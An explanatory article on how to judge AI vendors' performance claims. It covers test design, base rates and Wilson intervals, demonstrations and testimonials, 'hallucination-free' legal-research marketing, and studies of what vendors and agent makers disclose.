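# AI performance claims and the shortage of published evaluation data

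## What a performance claim says and what would support it

A performance claim is a vendor's statement about how well an artificial intelligence (AI) product does a task, such as that a transcription service is "98 percent accurate" or that a drafting assistant halves the time it takes to write a report. Vendors put such figures in advertisements, sales presentations and bids for contracts. The figure may come from an evaluation, which is a test of a stated system on stated cases, scored by a stated rule, or it may have very little behind it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), a study of what American public law requires of AI testing, argues that organisations often judge AI systems by fixed tests, internal demonstrations and short trials, none of which reveals much about performance in real use. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced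 draft guidance in January 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### What the figure leaves out

A company might claim, "Our tool detects fraudulent invoices with 95 percent accuracy." Nobody outside the company could check this claim, because it omits nearly everything needed to repeat the test.

- Which version of the product did the vendor test? Software changes from month to month, and last year's score may belong to a tool that no longer exists.
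- Which invoices made up the test set, the collection of cases on which the tool ran? Crude fakes are easier to catch than frauds that got past an accounts department. If the tool learned from the same invoices during its development, the score will be too high.
- What is the metric, the rule that turns outcomes into a number? "Accuracy" might mean the share of all invoices that the tool sorted correctly, or the share of frauds that it caught.
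- What is the baseline, the result without the tool or with a rival one? If the clerks already catch 96 percent of frauds, a tool that catches 95 percent is no obvious bargain.
- How many invoices were there, and how many of them were fraudulent?
- What were the conditions of use? Clean digital files in one language are a gentler test than photographs of crumpled paper in four.
- Who ran the test?

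Official guidance for testers is similar. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside testers to define what they are measuring before they start, justify the test items and the metric, record the model version and settings, and report the result's uncertainty. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote it jointly.

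Published scores seldom come with that much detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 public results for 5,816 AI models and sorted them into some 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The missing settings were often basic, such as the limit on answer length. The collection covers models on public tests, so the percentage can't be applied to commercial products.

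A fully documented test can still be too narrow to support the claim based on it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. They apply these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences, gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and largely fails to support one about general reasoning. Similarly, if the invoice tool's test set held only duplicate invoices, the vendor would have evidence about duplicates but none about invented suppliers or inflated prices.

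### The model and the product

In this field, a model is the trained AI itself, and a product is the model plus the data sources, instructions, software and settings that a customer uses. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) similarly uses "AI system" to mean a language model together with the other components of the user-facing product, such as databases and an organisation's own documents.

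In the invoice tool, one program might read the text off a scanned page while another looks up the supplier in a database. A language model, which the vendor rents from a different company, would receive both results with written instructions and return a suspicion score. A final program would raise an alarm if the score passed a threshold. A misread digit or an out-of-date supplier list can spoil the outcome however good the model is, and a well-kept database may let a mediocre model do good work. The model's score on a public test therefore doesn't measure how well the whole product performs on invoices.

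A model's name also doesn't fully determine how it behaves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", for example because one limits how much text the model can take in, or stores the model's internal numbers at lower precision to save money.

### Who ran the test

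A vendor's own test is evidence, since the vendor knows the product and has the data. But the vendor also chooses the cases, the metric and when to stop, and then decides whether to publish the result. An independent evaluation is one whose design, conduct and publication the vendor does not control. By that definition, a test that the vendor only pays for can be independent, but a university study that the vendor can veto is not.

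Bias can enter a score without dishonesty. Developers run the tool on a batch of invoices, adjust the instructions and the alarm threshold until the errors shrink, and report the score on that same batch. The tool now fits those invoices better than it will fit new ones. The International Network's guidance calls this failure to keep separate data for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning a test. One remedy is to withhold the test cases from the developer altogether. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that scores models on previously unseen data. At a workshop reported on by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, made the wider complaint that "companies write their own tests and they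 grade themselves".

Second testers are scarce, so it is hard to know how much difference they make. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of their pairings of a model with a test. They could compare figures from more than one organisation for 181 sets of results, and in 94 of these the figures differed by more than their 5 percent threshold. These differences do not show that anyone inflated a score, because the testers may have used different settings and the threshold makes no allowance for chance.

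### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose the vendor now specifies that the tool has 95 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 95 percent of fraudulent invoices, and 95 percent specificity, meaning it leaves 95 percent of honest invoices unflagged. Suppose also that the base rate, the share of a customer's invoices that are fraudulent, is 2 percent. The arithmetic for 10,000 invoices is as follows.

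| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent invoices | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest invoices | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of the tool's 680 alarms, 190 are correct, or about 28 percent. Statisticians call this share the precision. It is low because honest invoices outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate on honest invoices produces more alarms than a high detection rate on fraudulent ones. Whether 28 percent is good enough depends on the use. A clerk who reviews 680 flagged invoices instead of 10,000 may be very happy with the tool, but a company that lets it block payments automatically will hold up 490 honest bills to stop 190 fraudulent ones.

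A test set with a higher share of fraud than the customer sees can hide this problem. If half the invoices in the vendor's test set were fraudulent, 95 percent of the tool's alarms would have been correct, and the vendor could truthfully report that figure. At the customer's 2 percent base rate, only 28 percent of alarms would be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system sorts correctly, is an even worse guide. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, points out that when one category is rare, a system can have high accuracy while seldom or never finding it. With the numbers above, a program that never flags an invoice is 98 percent accurate. A tool could miss all 200 frauds, wrongly flag 300 honest invoices, and still have the advertised 95 percent accuracy.

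### The size of the test

Suppose instead that the vendor tried the tool on 50 invoices and it sorted 45 correctly. That is 90 percent, but another 50 invoices would probably have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. The usual level is 95 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that, at this level, if testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh cases, 95 percent of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate.

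For small tests Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval. With k correct answers out of n, and z = 1.96 for the 95 percent level, the Wilson interval has its centre at

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

and extends on either side by

z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²).

If a tool gets 45 out of 50 invoices right, the interval is centred on 87.1 percent with a half-width of 8.5 points, so it runs from about 79 to 96 percent. A test of this size cannot distinguish a tool that gets one invoice in five wrong from one that gets one in twenty-five wrong. With 450 correct out of 500, the interval narrows to between 87 and 92 percent.

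The more familiar textbook formula for a confidence interval, which rests on the central limit theorem, is unreliable near a perfect score, the range vendors like to report. For 50 correct answers out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the tool never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from about 93 to 100 percent.

The problem is worse when fraud is rare, because sensitivity is measured only on the fraudulent invoices in the test. At a 2 percent base rate, a test set of 1,500 invoices contains only 30 frauds. Anglin calculates that a measured sensitivity of 88 percent on 30 positive cases has a Wilson interval of about 72 to 96 percent. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported such metrics for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. Small tests are common because experts have to label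 the cases. Bowyer and colleagues describe CUAD, a specialised test set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to build.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in sampling. If all 50 invoices came from one customer, the formula would still give 79 to 96 percent, but other customers would have little reason to rely on it. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the fixed questions without differing reliably on the wider population. A buyer nearly always wants to know the accuracy on the wider population, because the model will be processing new invoices.

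### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for a performance claim comes in several forms, and a reader can learn different things from each.

| Kind of evidence | For the invoice tool | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | A customer says that the tool caught a large fraud | That it has worked at least once |
| Internal test | The vendor scores the tool on invoices it selected | How the tool did on those cases, with the vendor's settings |
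| Published benchmark | Testers score the tool, or only its model, on a fixed set of documents that they use for many systems | How it ranks against the others on that set |
| External test | Testers use invoices from companies whose data played no part in building the tool | Whether performance carries over to new cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers write a plan first, then follow the tool through months of live invoices | How it performs in ordinary work, at the real base rate |
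| Randomised trial | Chance decides which clerks work with the tool | Whether the tool itself changes the outcome, such as money lost to fraud |

The order is only a rough ranking. A careless trial can be weaker evidence than a careful external test, and a buyer who only wants to know whether the tool reads Portuguese does not need a trial. But claims about benefit ("halves report-writing time", "cuts fraud losses by a third") concern the effects on people and money when an organisation adopts the product, and a test-set score cannot show those effects. Comparing the months before and after the purchase cannot show them either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the organisation may have changed other things at the same time, or that the people who took up the tool may already have been keener. Random assignment deals with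 both problems, provided that the people without the tool do work without it and the vendor does not update the product during the trial.

Two studies of AI coding tools show what randomisation can add and how it can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced software developers for the first, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises. They completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. According to METR (2026), the tools slowed the work by 20 percent. The developers had substantially overestimated how much the tools would speed them up, so their testimonials would have made the tools look better than the measurements did. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the result does not establish how later ones perform. METR began a larger study in August 2025 but came to regard its data as unreliable, mainly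 because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI. Their absence probably makes the estimated speedup too low.

Buyers often look for evidence of these kinds and find none. Missing data is different from bad performance. An invoice tool with no published test might catch nearly every fraud or hardly any, and its vendor might have tested it thoroughly in private or never at all. Reuel and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing the gaps in their own collection as "properties of the public reporting record not of the evaluation".

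## How demonstrations, testimonials and borrowed scores stand in for results

A buyer who finds no published test of a product will still find plenty of material about it. The vendor gives a demonstration, quotes satisfied customers, names a percentage of time saved, and may mention the underlying model's score on a public benchmark. Some vendors have promised that their product never makes a certain kind of error. Much of this material is true, but a buyer can read all of it without learning how often the product works.

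Many of the best-documented examples come from legal software, because lawyers who file false citations have to explain the errors to a judge, and some have described the sales claims they believed.

### The prepared demonstration

A demonstration shows that the product has done a task at least once, on cases and settings that the presenter chose. It helps buyers see what the tool looks like and how staff would work with it, but it doesn't show them what happened in rehearsal.

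Suppose an invoice tool catches 60 percent of forged invoices. A presenter who tests it on 20 forgeries the day before will find about 12 that it catches, and can show any five of them without faking anything. A tool that catches 95 percent allows the same demonstration, so the five catches are almost no evidence of how good the tool is. If the buyer picks the five forgeries, the weaker tool catches all of them about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵) and the stronger one about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), so five catches are decent evidence.

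Vendors want to give demonstrations because they lead to sales. Spellbook, a legal software company, has advertised on its website "Demo Spellbook, get an Oura Ring 5*" (the ring is a wearable health tracker). The gift doesn't make the demonstration any less accurate.

In *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, June 2026), the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin quotes an attorney who had to account for invented case law in a court filing. The attorney had been wary of AI because of horror stories about hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. Then the company behind a drafting tool called Eve "made several presentations to my law firm" and gave assurances about safeguards "to minimize hallucinations". Eve's website describes its approach as "Trust but Verify". The attorney was defending a mistake, so the account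 may favor the attorney. Even if it is accurate, it includes no false claim by the vendor. Safeguards can reduce errors and still leave many, and the attorney doesn't mention being told an error rate.

### Customer stories

A customer story shows that one organisation was pleased with a product and often includes a figure to support this, but it leaves out all the other customers.

If a vendor has 200 customers and its product succeeds for 1 in 10 of them, it has about 20 successes, enough for a page of 12 customer stories. If the product succeeds for 9 in 10, the vendor has about 180 successes and can publish the same page. The page leaves out the other 188 customers, of whom about 8 were successes in the first case and about 168 in the second.

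The page provides almost no evidence of which product a buyer is looking at. If customers succeed or fail independently, the weaker product has a 98.3 percent chance of producing at least 12 successes, and the stronger one is practically certain to. A buyer who initially thought it equally likely to be either product should therefore raise the probability that it is the stronger one from 50 percent to only 1 / (1 + 0.983), or 50.4 percent.

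The result depends on how many successes the vendor has to choose from. Suppose that only half of the satisfied customers agree to appear, perhaps because a contract restricts what they may say in public. The weaker product then yields about 10 willing customers on average, and reaches 12 only about 30 percent of the time. The same buyer should now be about 77 percent confident that the product is the stronger one. If the vendor has 2,000 customers instead of 200, the page is again worthless as evidence, while 12 successes from a vendor with only 15 customers would be very good evidence. So it helps a lot to know how many customers the vendor has and how many of them it asked.

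The successes described in customer testimonials may also have nothing to do with the product, since most testimonials compare the months before and after a purchase. Even if a tool had no effect, about half of its customers would see their work get faster after buying it, and they could honestly say so.

Stories of other people's failures can also help a vendor. *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, a pressroom article from LexisNexis, which sells legal databases and an AI research tool, describes an Alabama family who lost a trust dispute because their lawyer cited "cases that do not exist", and two Oregon lawyers whom a judge sanctioned $110,000. These stories contain no information about how often LexisNexis's own tool makes mistakes, so they cannot show that a specialist tool would have prevented the errors, though a reader may well conclude that it would.

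LexisNexis calls the Oregon figure the largest AI hallucination "penalty" in American legal history. The total is accurate, but most of it was legal fees. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which comes from another company with an interest in legal AI, breaks it down into a $15,500 penalty and $94,704 of fees.

### Time saved and problems resolved

Percentages look more like test results than stories do. The trouble is usually in what the vendor counted.

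Companies that sell customer-service chatbots tend to quote a "resolution rate", often meaning the share of conversations that end without a handover to a human. If 1,000 people write in and 600 conversations end that way, the vendor reports a rate of 60 percent. But if 150 of those 600 people gave up and another 100 telephoned the next day, the chatbot solved the problem for only 350 of the 1,000, or 35 percent. The vendor's figure is correct under its own definition, but the buyer probably wanted to know the share of problems solved.

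Software development has the same difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a coding tool built on them, published an internal study that found a large self-assessed gain in productivity and a rise in the number of pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) each engineer completed per day. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, objects that this count measures the volume of output rather than productivity. Developers can split the same work into more pull requests, and more code also means more to check. The review cites measurements by Faros AI covering 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains did. A vendor could accurately report the individual gains and omit these other increases.

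A time saving can also come from a sound experiment on an unrepresentative task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that found a 56 percent speedup with AI assistance when the task was to write a very basic web server that passed a set of automatic checks. Most programming isn't like that, and the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

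### Why sincere users misjudge the effect

A user who finishes a task with an AI tool has to guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Testimonials have this weakness even though users have first-hand experience of the product and no reason to flatter the vendor.

Becker and colleagues ran METR's randomised trial of 16 developers and could check the developers' forecasts against measurements. The developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each listed real pending tasks and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI, before a random draw decided which tasks would allow it. On those tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

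The researchers defined the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. A negative number means the work took less time on average with AI allowed.

| Estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
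| Measured effect | +19% |

At the end of the study, the developers believed that a job taking 100 minutes without AI would take about 80 with it. Based on the measured effect, it would take 119 minutes. The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 percent slower, but the developers' estimate lies well outside it.

The developers misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it, though the trial doesn't suggest that they logged their working time carelessly. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They also warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work.

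The slowdown did not recur in the follow-up that METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18 percent less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the saving was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero. The study probably missed larger savings because some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the newer models bring "material acceleration".

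A critic who quotes the 19 percent slowdown against a vendor's 2026 coding tool is therefore making much the same mistake as the vendor, applying a number to a product that nobody tested. The 2025 trial still gives reason to be wary of self-reports. But it is a single study of 16 people, and METR knows of no other that compared perceived and measured gains in the same group, so the usual size of the error is unknown and may well be different today.

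People still report large gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave median answers of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because people spend time on tasks that AI makes easy. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed one.

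METR has some reasons to think that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public output from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Respondents may still have believed their answers, just as a real customer quoted in a vendor's testimonial may sincerely believe that a product made them "three times faster".

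### Scores borrowed from the underlying model

A vendor with no results for its own product can quote what the developer says about the performance of the model inside it. Salaudeen and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim that Claude has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". A company that builds a contract-review tool on either model can quote the developer's claim accurately even if it has no results for the tool itself.

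The buyer then has to assume that the model's score applies to the product built around it, and that the benchmark measures the ability its name suggests. Psychologists and AI researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks support claims about AI performance in *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the Oxford Internet Institute. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts answer a fixed set of questions about each.

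Most of the papers (78 percent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 percent took their test items entirely from data that was easy to get. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

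Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics contest that AI developers often use as a test. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that are easy to handle. A high AIME score is good evidence that a model can answer AIME questions, but weaker evidence that it can do calculations with awkward numbers, which accounts departments do every day.

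Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. Such checks matter when vendors advertise small leads. On the science benchmark GPQA, which has 448 questions, a score of 85 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from chance alone, so a vendor's lead of 86 percent to a rival's 85 may be noise.

The percentages in the review are approximate, since two experts who independently coded a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, and the benchmarks vendors cite may be better or worse than those. Even when a borrowed score is accurate, the buyer may know little about either leap.

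### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Unlike the other forms of pitch, an absolute promise can be refuted by one counterexample. No test of ordinary size can confirm it, though. If a tool answered 200 questions without error, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its error rate would still run from zero to about 1.9 percent.

Legal research companies began promising in 2023 that their AI tools avoided hallucinations, after newspapers reported on lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. Casetext said its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database and bought Casetext in 2023, wrote that "we avoid" hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

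The companies based their confidence on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents, then passes their text to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then work from real cases instead of its memory of them. But the search may return the wrong case, or one that a later court has overruled, and the model may misread the right one.

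*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the promises. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance so that they couldn't pick questions to suit the results. They ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and the general-purpose model GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or cited a source for a statement the source didn't support.

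All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but each still did so between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, compared with 42 percent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. With about 200 questions, chance might move the lowest hallucination rate to 12 percent or the highest to 40, but it would not bring either to zero. The researchers chose some questions to expose weaknesses, so lawyers with routine queries may have seen fewer errors.

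Whether LexisNexis's promise was false depends on what "linked" means. If the company meant only that each link led to a real document, an answer could be wrong without breaking the promise. In a trial query before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The LexisNexis blog post did say that "our promise is not perfection", but a busy lawyer would more easily remember the headline.

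Charlotin used archived copies of vendors' websites to see what happened to the wording.

| Vendor | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in the title of a 2024 blog post | "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations" in the title of the same post |
| Casetext, later Thomson Reuters | CoCounsel "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters aims to reduce hallucinations and tells users to verify everything |
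| vLex | Its database would "ensure only real cases and materials are referenced" | "Trust but verify" |
| CourtAid | "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" | The 2023 post is still online, but later marketing does not seem to repeat the claim |
| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free AI" | The company dropped the phrase but still implies the claim |

LexisNexis also removed the post's opening paragraph, but the old promise remains in the web address and in a version for Australian readers. The order of events is consistent with the Stanford test having made absolute claims hard to defend, but it doesn't prove that the test caused the edits. Charlotin had expected to find that vendors boasted and then retreated, but the main ones had been somewhat more cautious than that. Thomson Reuters, for instance, told lawyers to check the sources in the same piece that said it avoided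 hallucinations.

At least one lawyer has defended false citations by quoting LexisNexis's paragraph to the court and pleading reliance on the company's "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The judge fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered the lawyer to inform the bar. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, lists a similar defence in *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* (2025). In that lawsuit, a federal judge in California could not find one of the cases a lawyer had cited and doubted the relevance of two real ones. The lawyer replied that he had used Lexis+ AI, which the company marketed as free of hallucinated citations. The parties later dismissed the lawsuit.

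Law360 reports that lawyers increasingly name particular legal AI tools when they explain such errors. These lawyers have a motive to share the blame, and the tool at fault can be hard to identify. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tools and Google's Gemini for one outline, and about nine of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong.

Some vendors appear never to have promised error-free output. Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey, an early legal AI company, had ever advertised it. Harvey instead published its hallucination rate and a hallucination benchmark in 2024, so publishing such data was possible, whatever kept its competitors from doing so. Charlotin found no overclaiming by Legora either, though few archived copies of its site exist. The comparison covers only written marketing, and salespeople and trainers may have made bolder claims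 in person.

Charlotin, who offers a citation checker in this market, also criticizes people who cite the Stanford figures against today's tools. Charlotin considered the study "old and outdated" by June 2026 and said it had not covered the newest models even when it appeared. That same month, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still stated in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". Those rates describe three products as they were in the first half of 2024.

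Legal research tools still make errors. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer whose tool had invented three quotations and misstated two rulings, although every case he cited was real. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk persists even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Charlotin's database of such cases had reached 2,184 decisions worldwide by October 2026, most of them from US courts. It can't be used to calculate an error rate for any product, because nobody has counted the filings in which the same tools made no mistakes.

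## What vendors disclose when they are asked for results

Buyers who distrust a vendor's sales material can ask for test results, and some American cities and counties now do this with a standard form. Researchers have read what vendors wrote on it. Other researchers have counted how much the makers of AI agents and their underlying models publish about their tests. These studies measure disclosure, so they don't show how well the products work or how much testing vendors do in private.

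### The GovAI FactSheet

The form is based on the model card, a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes its purpose, test results and limits. Researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and IBM published a similar "FactSheet" for AI services the same year. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023, adapted the idea for public purchasing. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. Vendors answer in text boxes and can write as much or as little as they like. One question is "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?"

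The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed forms, and vendors usually have to submit one before they can join. Its reviewers mainly check that forms are complete and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed the 39 forms that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, including some that are not public. Two of the researchers independently marked the answers from 1 to 3, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and then resolved their disagreements through discussion. On performance, vendors got a 1 if they offered only reassurance, a 2 if they gave a result without explaining the test, and a 3 if they gave the method and the results, named who ran the test, and said when they would test again.

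No answer about performance got a 3. Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no performance results. In 18 of those 21, the vendor named or alluded to a metric but gave no number. Some mentioned word error rate, a standard measure of transcription mistakes, without giving their product's rate. These vendors evidently knew that performance could be measured, but it is unclear whether they had measured it.

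The forms that did contain results were hard to interpret, because vendors mostly described their test data as "internal" or "proprietary". None had used a public test set, so an outsider could not rerun the test or compare two products on the same cases. One vendor answered the question about performance with a claim about benefit rather than accuracy, a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

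Vendors did much better at describing what their products were for. Sixteen forms got full marks on intended use and its limits, and often clearly described tools for processing building permits or spotting run-down property. Twenty-two forms got the lowest mark on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

The marks involve judgement, because Kuehnert and colleagues had to decide which of the 23 questions matched each part of the scale, and other researchers might have matched them differently. The finding that 21 forms had no results is more reliable, since it depends mostly on whether the vendor wrote a result in the box.

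It is harder to say how far the finding extends beyond these 39 forms, because they aren't a random sample of vendors to local government. If they were, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share without results would run from 39 to 68 percent. Kuehnert and colleagues mention that hundreds of vendors use the FactSheet, so many may have sent theirs straight to a customer. Vendors that join a coalition for responsible AI may also be more open than most, in which case the shortage elsewhere would be worse. But several vendors told the researchers that they treated the public registry as a place to advertise, and they might give a serious buyer more detail in private. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

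### "90% response accuracy"

One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This answer is more informative than most because it includes a number. Kuehnert and colleagues define an evaluation as a set of test data plus a metric. By that definition, the vendor named a metric but didn't describe the test data.

Suppose the product is a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. As with the invoice tool, an official would want to know which version the vendor tested, on how many questions, and how well the city's telephone staff answer the same ones. The official would also need to know:

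- **Where the test questions came from.** Questions that the vendor's staff wrote while looking at the city's website are easier than the ones residents send, which may be misspelled, or may be two questions in one.
- **Whose documents the chatbot used.** A chatbot that the vendor has adjusted for one city's tidy website may do worse with another city's scanned PDFs.
- **What counted as correct, and who decided.** An answer might name the right office and the wrong deadline. The grader might have been a city clerk, the vendor's engineer or another AI model.
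- **What happened when the chatbot declined to answer.** If it answered 60 questions out of 100 and got 54 of them right, it was right in 90 percent of its answers but helped with only 54 percent of the questions.
- **How bad the wrong answers were.** A mistake about library opening hours costs a resident a walk. A mistake about the deadline for a tax appeal could cost much more.

A useful answer would still fit in the response box. For instance, a vendor might write that in March two city clerks graded the current version on 600 questions drawn at random from last year's calls, and that it answered 510 correctly, declined 30 and got 60 wrong, including 14 where it gave a false date or fee. An accuracy of 85 percent would look less impressive in a brochure than 90 percent, but the official could use this result to assess the product.

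In the researchers' example of an answer that deserved a 2, the vendor of a chatbot for office staff defined its metric in one sentence and reported a score of 79.5 percent against a target of 90. Few advertisements disclose a missed target, as this vendor did, but the official still wouldn't know what the 79.5 percent was a percentage of.

### What the makers of AI agents publish

An AI agent is a product that carries out a multi-step task, such as filling in a form on a website or updating a company's customer records, with little human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, recorded what the public could learn about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

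The researchers began with 95 candidate agents, which they found mainly by asking AI models to search for them. To qualify, an agent had to work with some independence, handle general tasks, be open to the public and require no programming by the customer. It also had to be prominent in at least one way, such as drawing 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. The final list had 12 chat products (such as ChatGPT and Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

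Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 entries for each product from websites, manuals, papers and demonstrations. One researcher handled each entry across all 30 products, and a colleague checked the work. The researchers ran no tests of their own. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Many people who quote such counts forget this distinction.

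The index covers both performance and safety. The makers of nine of the 30 products reported scores on capability benchmarks, which tested how well the products could operate a computer or write code.

Safety tests check whether an agent will cause harm, for example by obeying malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The makers of 25 of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 products and could document it for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An agent could pass every safety test and still fail half its tasks, so the figure of 25 isn't the number of products without performance data. The nine benchmark scores also don't show that those nine agents are safe, because an agent could do its tasks very well and still give a customer's password to a hostile website.

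The researchers found no information for 227 of their 1,350 entries, and 135 of those gaps were among the 240 entries on safety and evaluation. That is 56 percent of that group, compared with about 8 percent of all other entries, which ranged from prices to user interfaces. The 56 percent figure is slightly unfair to the companies, because one of the eight safety entries for each product covered known security incidents, and the 22 products with none listed may not have had any. Without that entry, the share is about 54 percent.

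Business platforms had the most gaps, with 69 of 104 safety and evaluation entries empty (66 percent), compared with 44 percent for chat products. Their makers tended to document compliance with data-security standards instead. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, lists several compliance certificates for its Breeze agents and mentions that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but gives neither the method nor the results of that test. These certificates can reassure buyers about data protection, but they don't show how often an agent updates the wrong customer's record.

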